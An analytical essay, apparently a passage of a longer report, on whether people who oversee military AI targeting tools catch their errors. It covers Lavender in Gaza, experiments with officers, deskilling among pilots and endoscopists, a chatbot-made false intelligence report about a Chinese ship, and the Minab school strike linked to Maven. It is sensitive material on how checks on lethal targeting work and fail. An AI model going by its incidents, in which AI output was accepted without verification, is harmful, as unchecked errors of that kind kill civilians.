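The Washington Times (2024) reports that +972 relied on six unnamed officers with first-hand experience. Only one of them gave the 20-second figure, and that officer could not know how long officers in every other unit took. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's story is not independent confirmation.

The error rate has a somewhat better basis. According to Ynet, the sources said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% of them accurate, after which the military approved its extensive use. This figure doesn't measure how often officers accepted Lavender's mistakes. *Expedient or Reckless* (Elliott, 2024) adds that, according to the sources, Lavender marked 37,000 men after an intelligence unit had loosened its search criteria. At a 10% error rate,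 3,700 of them would be mistakes. The number could be higher if the unit drew its sample before it loosened the criteria. If everyone on the list was a man, checking the target's sex would have caught none of the mistakes.

The IDF, Israel's military, replied that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives required analysts to verify targets independently. A spokesperson could know what the directives required without knowing whether analysts followed them. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. He thinks both accounts could be largely true, with the military describing how it designed its tools and the sources describing how officers used them.

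As evidence of haste, Elliott notes that the air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them, and doubts that so few could do it diligently. But ten lawyers could spend nearly 17 minutes on each target, so the pace of the strikes does not by itself imply 20-second checks. In a reply to Elliott, a former military lawyer added that lawyers cannot always review every target in a large war, and that unnamed sources may be biased.

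*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Their accounts fit the military's description of Lavender as a database. They said it listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. But at least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied between units. Some officers confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing the person discuss their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

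The 20-second check was therefore probably the practice in some units, not the whole army. Nobody has published a log of what the analysts opened or a count of the wrong listings they rejected, so their rate of commission errors cannot be calculated.

Some officers may have skipped the raw intelligence because commanders had told them that a listing was sufficient, rather than because of their own automation bias. Training those officers to be more sceptical would do little unless the commanders also changed the instructions.

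### Human analysts and AI as sources

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with serving military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July. They replicated the interface and functions of an Israeli targeting system. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler describe the design as a survey in which participants assess intelligence about simulated targets. The intelligence comes from either an AI or human analysts, and the researchers wanted to know which source participants would defer to more.

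Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

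In a summary on Schneier on Security, a reader wrote that the second experiment supplied the extra detail as three pieces of source data for each strike. The reader also wrote that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

### Preferring a source and detecting an error

The result is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would notice that the machine had picked the wrong target. The researchers describe how they compared the two sources but do not mention planting errors. Unless some recommendations were known to be wrong, the study cannot show whether a refusal prevented a mistake or was itself a mistake.

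Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are sound and 20 name the wrong person. Officers approve 76 of the 100 when they come from a human analyst and 66 when they come from an AI. The table shows two ways this ten-point gap could arise.

| | Sound strikes approved (of 80) | Wrong strikes approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human source | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| AI source, officers generally more reluctant | 56 | 10 | 66 |
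| AI source, officers better at spotting errors | 62 | 4 | 78 |

The reluctant officers are more willing to object to the AI (their criterion, c, falls from 0.55 to 0.26), but they are no better at telling wrong strikes from sound ones (d′ goes from 0.59 to 0.52). In the last row, d′ rises to 1.60. A researcher who records only approvals would count 66 in both cases and could not distinguish them. The West Point experiment avoided this problem because its advice was right or wrong at random.

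A preference for human analysts doesn't rule out automation bias. The reluctant officers still approve half of the AI's wrong strikes. People can trust a machine less than a colleague and still trust it too much, particularly if they also trust the colleague too much.

The larger gap at high collateral damage might mean that people trust AI less when more lives are at stake, but it could also arise without any change in trust. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 95% of the time and the AI 90%. When few civilians are at risk, the officer approves any strike with at least an 80% chance of being right, so both sources' recommendations pass. When many are at risk, the officer requires 93%, and only the human analyst's recommendation passes. If the AI really is less reliable, the officer's refusal is a sensible decision and not algorithm aversion.

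### Whether more detail made the decisions better

Shandler and his colleagues conclude that explanatory features reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. Equal approval rates do not show that the officers' decisions improved, although more thought should help. Suppose the reluctant officers in the table see more detail and approve ten more of the AI's strikes, which closes the gap. If all ten are sound, the officers make 76 correct decisions instead of 66. If six of the ten are wrong, they make 64, and they approve 16 strikes on the wrong people instead of 10.

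The effect of added detail probably depends on whether it can expose the error, as with the explanations and sources in earlier experiments. Six officers told Kingsley and his fellow reporters that the Israeli databases sometimes contained outdated information. A screen that shows a phone registered to a known militant makes the recommendation look stronger. If it also shows that the registration is four years old, the officer has a reason to check who carries the phone now. Researchers could plant outdated records in the replica and test whether the added detail reduced approval of those strikes in particular.

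The gap may also not have closed completely. If half of the 2,015 personnel took part in the second experiment, split evenly between the two sources, and each made one decision, the margin of error on the gap would be about six percentage points either way. A modest preference for human analysts could fall within that margin, although the margin would be narrower if each person judged several strikes. The researchers also tested more and less detail in separate experiments. Unless they assigned people to the experiments at random, differences between the two groups could account for part of the change.

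### Why officers at war might behave differently

A survey can hardly reproduce the conditions analysts worked under in the first weeks of the Gaza war, and its participants lose nothing by refusing a strike. According to Kingsley, the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers said that many analysts were encouraged to propose a certain number of new ones each day. One precaution, tracing the phones of a building's other residents, could take more than an hour. At that rate, an analyst expected to propose ten targets a day would need more than ten hours for that step alone, whereas ten 20-second checks take three minutes and 20 seconds.

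Repetition also matters. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulation, constant reliability made people worse at monitoring the automation within about 20 minutes, and tiredness over weeks of long shifts would presumably add to this. Feedback might have made analysts more careful, but they got little. Eleven officers told the New York Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so people who approved a wrong target would often never have found out.

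Knowing that they were being studied may also have affected participants' answers, a possibility raised by one reader on Schneier on Security. The researchers planned the work after reports from Gaza had made AI targeting controversial, so some participants may have wanted to show that they didn't simply approve whatever the AI recommended. Others may have approved strikes more readily than they would in real life, because the strikes were imaginary and nobody would be killed.

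Shereshevsky replies that the critics rarely have empirical evidence either. He argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the rubber-stamp claim until it risks becoming conventional wisdom, while overlooking research on people's reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He is right that a handful of anonymous accounts cannot establish how common rubber-stamping was. But his experiments measured what personnel chose in a simulation, not the wartime conduct that those accounts describe.

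Both can be accurate, because the alternatives were different. Participants in the study judged a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. An officer in Gaza with a Lavender listing and a daily number to reach often had no human recommendation, and the alternative was to do the analysis themselves. Someone who prefers a colleague's recommendation may still accept the machine's when no colleague has had time to produce one.

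Shereshevsky himself worries more about the volume of targets. He compares a hypothetical traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human analysts' targets but, out of strong aversion to the AI, only 40% of its targets, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the analysts and about 7,300 from the AI. If one in ten of those 7,300 were a mistake, there would be 730 wrong strikes, so even a strong reluctance to approve each recommendation would not offset the increase in their number. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany also argue, on theoretical grounds, that the capacity to generate so many targets could greatly increase destruction even if every target were lawful, because armed forces have never before been able to attack everything the law permits.

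### What US officers say they trust

In an October 2023 experiment, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to read one of five scenarios about military AI and rate their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Four scenarios varied whether the AI served tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine supervised, and the fifth specified neither. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine supervision, 18.8% below the unspecified scenario. With human supervision, the drop was 10.5%.

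Officers also supported one use of AI, tactical decisions under machine supervision, more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept the kind of warfare their services are planning for. Questionnaires about trust may therefore not predict what officers will do, since an officer who reports little trust in a system may still approve its adoption, and perhaps its recommendations.

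Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes a more detailed experiment at the same colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war. The descriptions randomly combined nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian casualties it caused, the soldiers it saved and who regulated it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets the researcher estimate how much each feature on its own changes the officers' ratings. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and over 800 ratings.

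On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with none, but which other countries had adopted the technology made no clear difference. Civilian casualties had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower with the most casualties than with the fewest, or about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. The difference was this large partly because Lushenko chose a wide range, from two casualties or fewer to 1,000 or more. A narrower range would probably have made casualties look less important relative to precision.

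One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Lavender's reported 90% falls short of that, though a human formally approved each target. But Lushenko's officers were told the system's precision and the casualties before they gave their ratings. In a war they would have to find out the precision and guess the casualties. The ratings therefore show which facts officers consider important, but not whether they would look for those facts with a queue of targets waiting. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. In Daly's study, busier participants accepted doubtful advice more often but did not report trusting it more.

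In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. This need not conflict with the low rate at which Kahn's West Point cadets followed wrong advice, because an officer who is willing to work with a system that is wrong one time in ten can still catch most of its mistakes if they can identify the target without it.

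## Loss of unaided skill among pilots and endoscopists

Operators may lose the skill of identifying targets unaided once a machine does it for them. Suppose a system labels vehicles hostile or friendly and is right 90% of the time, and the operator's mistakes are independent of the system's. If the operator is also right 90% of the time, the system is wrong in half of their disagreements, so a disagreement is a good reason to look again. If the operator's accuracy falls to 70%, the system is wrong in 21% of disagreements. At 50% it is wrong in 10%, the same as its overall error rate, so the operator's disagreement no longer helps show whether the system is wrong.

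### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation could cause operators of industrial plants to lose their skills. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may have become an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because a plant that needs manual control probably has something wrong with it.

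Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the operators who monitored automated plants in her day, having once run plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

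She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Her warning is a serious objection to planting failures during live work, but a less serious one to planting them in training, as the Berlin researchers did.

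Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning and contains few measurements. It does not establish how fast skills fade or which ones fade first.

### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot did routine tasks on request but did not point out problems.

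The pilots' hand-eye skills held up reasonably well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which displays steering guidance, turned off. Yet on arrivals flown by hand, they left their course only once in 96 assignments. They strayed from 11 of 48 assigned speeds with the flight director and 7 of 48 without it, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. They had more trouble during the busy climb after an abandoned landing, straying from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

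The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight computer and its map, they had to follow radio beacons, keep track of their position and work out what came next. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but four did not set the final approach course, seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

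The researchers then secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced three faults. Like the unannounced events in Skitka's experiments, these faults tested for omission errors, but in professionals.

| Planted fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
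| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults without an alert but had difficulties afterwards. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked them. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

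About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how actively they follow what the automation is doing.

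That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83. Someone who daydreams in a simulator may also make mistakes there without having lost any skill. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could show where the pilots were weak but not how far they had declined. They cite a 1971 experiment that gives better evidence of decline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. Well-learned hand-eye skills lasted, but cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. If the same is true of targeting, operators are especially vulnerable to losing skill, because their work is almost entirely cognitive.

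### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Endoscopists use a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI software marks possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others.

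The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so another change that winter could have caused the fall. A larger share of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the median age of all patients fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

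The change in workload is harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less carefully whether or not they have used AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent searching, and they acknowledge that the heavier workload could have affected their result.

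On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%. A heavier workload or lower-risk patients would reduce detection both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, AI would be unlikely to erode decades of skill in that time. Their explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which sounds more like a change in effort than a loss of ability.

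In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the colon. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

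### Later endoscopy studies

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

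These results do not refute the Polish ones. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, and the study did not count smaller polyps. The less experienced doctors also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time they were tested without it, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear some time after the AI is removed.

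*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared endoscopy rooms with and without AI at one Japanese hospital over three years. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, though the endoscopists' added experience over that time could have hidden a loss of unaided skill.

Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because it makes doctors worse at the unaided procedures used for comparison. A large American study partly addresses this by comparing 42 veterans' health facilities that received the devices with 97 that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the devices significantly increased detection. The benefit is therefore probably real, but this comparison does not measure how doctors perform when the device is off.

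### Lost skill, missing skill and withheld effort

An operator who does badly without the aid may have lost the skill, may never have acquired it, or may not be trying. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the first two deskilling and never-skilling, terms it credits to Berzin and Topol. A commander needs to know the cause, because refresher training won't help much if the operator can already do the task. Three unaided scores can usually distinguish the three causes.

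| | Before the aid | Now | Now, with a strong reason to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | High | Low | Low |
| Skill never acquired | Low or not measured | Low | Low |
| Effort withheld | High | Low | High |

Deskilling is the easiest skill problem to detect, according to *AI as Teammate* (2026), because earlier assessments show that the person was once competent. People who learn the job with the aid have no such record, so testers must compare them with others who learned without it. Many of the Patriot crews of 2003 were probably in this second group, since the Army trained them by rote and moved them on before they became proficient. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps gain basic competence before they use AI, which would also give testers an unaided score to compare with later ones.

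In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles alone before and after a session in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. Participants got faster on average whether or not they could buy hints, so a test without a control group would have found no harm. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.32 for those offered the cheapest hints. This difference is only suggestive because it met a looser standard of statistical significance than usual.

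The groups were equally accurate in the final test, but participants who had previously had the cheapest hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no hints. Scoring only accuracy would have missed this difference, and a similar delay could matter a great deal to someone with seconds to veto a strike. Participants also did worse alone than their earlier performance with the AI suggested, so exercises with the aid switched on cannot replace unaided tests.

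In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure effort separately. In their second experiment, 585 people worked on fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 71% of those three, and the control group solved 77%. People could skip a problem without penalty, and the AI group skipped 10% compared with 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The success rates on attempted problems were about 79% and 83%, so skipping accounts for only part of the gap.

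The rest of the gap may not reflect lost ability. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so some may have attempted the problems carelessly. The whole experiment took about 15 minutes, which is probably too short a time to forget how to work with fractions. More likely, the AI group had practised less or tried less. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, although participants chose how to use the AI.

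### Testing retention in a military unit

Armed forces have studied how quickly their personnel forget skills, but much of this work does not measure whether people who use an aid can still do the job without it. *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills* (Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues, 2007) tested how well 54 infantry captains could use a US Army digital command system after a two-day course and again eight weeks later. The captains could not practise in between, so the study measured the effect of complete disuse, whereas operators with an aid keep working on the same kind of task every day. In *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills*, Goodwin reports that units liked many of the Army's tools for assessing digital skills, but that researchers still needed to validate them.

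A unit about to receive a target-identification aid could run a more direct test. Testers would score every operator working without the aid, once before it arrives and again three, six and twelve months later. A random half of the teams would receive the aid a year late and serve as the comparison group. Without that group, testers could mistake the effect of a busy season or a change of personnel for deskilling, as researchers may have done with the effect of the extra patients in Poland.

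Each test needs new images, because operators may remember the old ones. The sets of images must be equally difficult, and testers can match them by trying them on people outside the unit. Testers should also give the sets to different teams in different orders, so that high scores on an easy set aren't mistaken for a recovery of skill.

The tests should score separately whether operators notice the shape under the tarpaulin (perception), can tell that it is a launcher (diagnosis), and enter the right commands in time (manual execution). With the lagging altimeter, all 16 of Casner's pilots noticed a problem and 13 diagnosed it, but only four kept to their altitude. Under a single pass mark, 12 pilots would have failed, which would have wrongly suggested that they needed to watch their instruments more closely.

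To check for withheld effort, testers could tell a random half of the operators that the session counts towards their qualification. If those operators do much better, the others were probably not trying. A recovery in scores after a few weeks without the aid would be weaker evidence of withheld effort, because practice could also restore a lost skill in that time.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% in the teams with the aid and from 80% to 77% in the comparison teams. The estimated effect of the aid is the difference between the two declines, a loss of five percentage points. If each group has 20 operators who judge 50 images per test, the margin of error is also about five points, and wider if some operators lose much more skill than others. One unit is therefore probably too small to reliably detect a loss of the size reported in Poland. Several units would have to use the same images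 and pool their results.

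## The false ship report, the Minab strike and the reporting of errors

Even operators who have kept their skills can catch an error only if they have access to evidence that contradicts it. During the 2026 US war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with AI. Officials discovered the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence. In the same war, a missile hit a school in the town of Minab, apparently because a US target database still listed the building as a military facility. The people who approved that strike may have had no evidence in front of them that the listing was wrong.

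### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story of the false ship report for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They wrote that in the spring an intelligence report had circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like any other. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed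 personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

This whole account comes from four unnamed people, only two of whom described the preparations to board. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding that never took place.

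Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. He also says that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials found the error, which makes the diagnosis hard to confirm. The analyst is the person most likely to have shown the bias. The officials found the mistake in the underlying intelligence, and the analyst had worked with at least some of it, so the analyst probably had access to evidence against the chatbot's answer. But the analyst may have had little time, and we don't know whether the chatbot expressed doubt or what the analyst would have concluded without it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks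 AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

The case against the officers who sent up the aircraft is weaker. They had a report in the usual format from a colleague, and may not have known that AI had any part in it. If they didn't know, they were trusting the intelligence service rather than a machine. Getting ready before anyone checked the report was also defensible, because aircraft can turn back and a real shipment might have escaped in the meantime.

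They did have a good reason to check before boarding, because the claim was so unusual. Suppose one cargo ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot flags 90% of those ships and 1% of the others. It will wrongly flag about 110 ships for every one it flags correctly, so a flagged ship has less than a 1% chance of carrying such parts. The analyst may have had other grounds for suspecting this ship, which would raise that chance, but officers reading the finished report could consider them only if the analyst had stated them.

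Testers could easily turn this incident into an experiment. Some officers would see a chatbot's false answer in its original form, while others would see the same claim in a standard intelligence report. If fewer officers in the second group opened the sources, the report format would be part of the problem.

### The school at Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession while at least 170 students were there. Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 teachers.

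The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. NPR (2026) reports that satellite images show a wall going up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to KSL's two sources, who had been briefed on the preliminary findings of a US investigation, Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

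The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains how the information stayed out of date. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database, which dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

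The role of AI is much less clear. The military was using the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture of the battlefield, identified which unit was best placed to strike each target, and generated attack plans. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude model, which Palantir had built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg reported that the school site was among Maven's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the people who compile target lists years before a war, and say that the military used AI mostly for unknown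 or moving targets.

These accounts are compatible if Maven recommended the site because it was already on the list. In that case, the error would have existed before any AI was involved. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable mistake on the target list, and Central Command declined to tell the newspaper whether AI had played a part.

| | Chinese ship | School at Minab |
|---|---|---|
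| Established | Little beyond the fact that CNN reported it | Missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people; a wall had separated it from the base since 2016 at the latest |
| Rests largely on unnamed sources | The false report, the analyst's use of a chatbot, the preparations to board and how officials found the error | The outdated target data, the unread note of 2019 and Maven's recommendation of the site |
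| Unknown | The real cargo, what the chatbot's answer said and how long the analyst had | What the people approving the strike saw, and whether anyone vetted this target |

US responsibility for the strike falls between the first two rows. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. The US has not formally accepted responsibility, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

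### What the people approving the strike could see

Cooper said in March that a human always makes the final decision about what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). That offers little protection if the human sees only the outdated record that the software used. The critical question about the Minab strike is therefore whether anything on the operator's screen contradicted the record, but nobody has published that information.

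The 2019 note was in a separate tool, so the operator probably never saw it. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If that means 2019, the images were taken after the wall was built and in the same year the analyst noticed the changes. An operator who studied the images, however, might have seen that the building was no longer part of the base, although a wall alone doesn't show that a building is a school. Semafor's sources also mention publicly available information about the school, but an operator would have had to look for it outside the target database.

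If the screen displayed no conflict, greater vigilance would not have helped, and a test of the operator would have been meaningless. Suppose testers plant 20 outdated records in a targeting system, but the contrary evidence reaches the screen in only eight cases. Operators catch six, which is 30% of all the errors but 75% of those they could have noticed. Perfect vigilance would raise the total only to eight, whereas connecting the databases so that the evidence always appears would raise it to 15 at the same 75% detection rate. Testers should therefore check what the system displays before they judge its operators.

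Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the public debate over whether an AI mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because AI is only one part of a system of people, data and procedures.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by O'Connor's account, but many of the fixed sites had been on lists for years, so checking could have started well before the campaign. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working week for about 13 analysts. But analysts also had to keep thousands of other entries current, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says they could not update all of the information before the strikes began. The US military also has an optional procedure, target vetting,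 for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

The Minab strike therefore does not prove automation bias. The operators may have had no contrary evidence, and the false label seems to have come from a database that people maintained by hand. The same error could have happened without AI. The Decoder notes that in Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. AI may still have made the error more dangerous by increasing the number of strikes, which left people less time for each one.

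Totals across many strikes also don't show how AI affected civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the article's figures for Somalia, where the military introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017. Monitors counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The US government had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven was introduced, which could explain why both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike rose. The Pentagon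 rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it.

### What changed in Maven afterwards

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes after Minab. The Yeshiva World's summary says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source information on civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

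These changes should put more conflicts on the screen, where operators might notice them. They also let testers check whether operators ignore a warning or rely too much on the absence of one.

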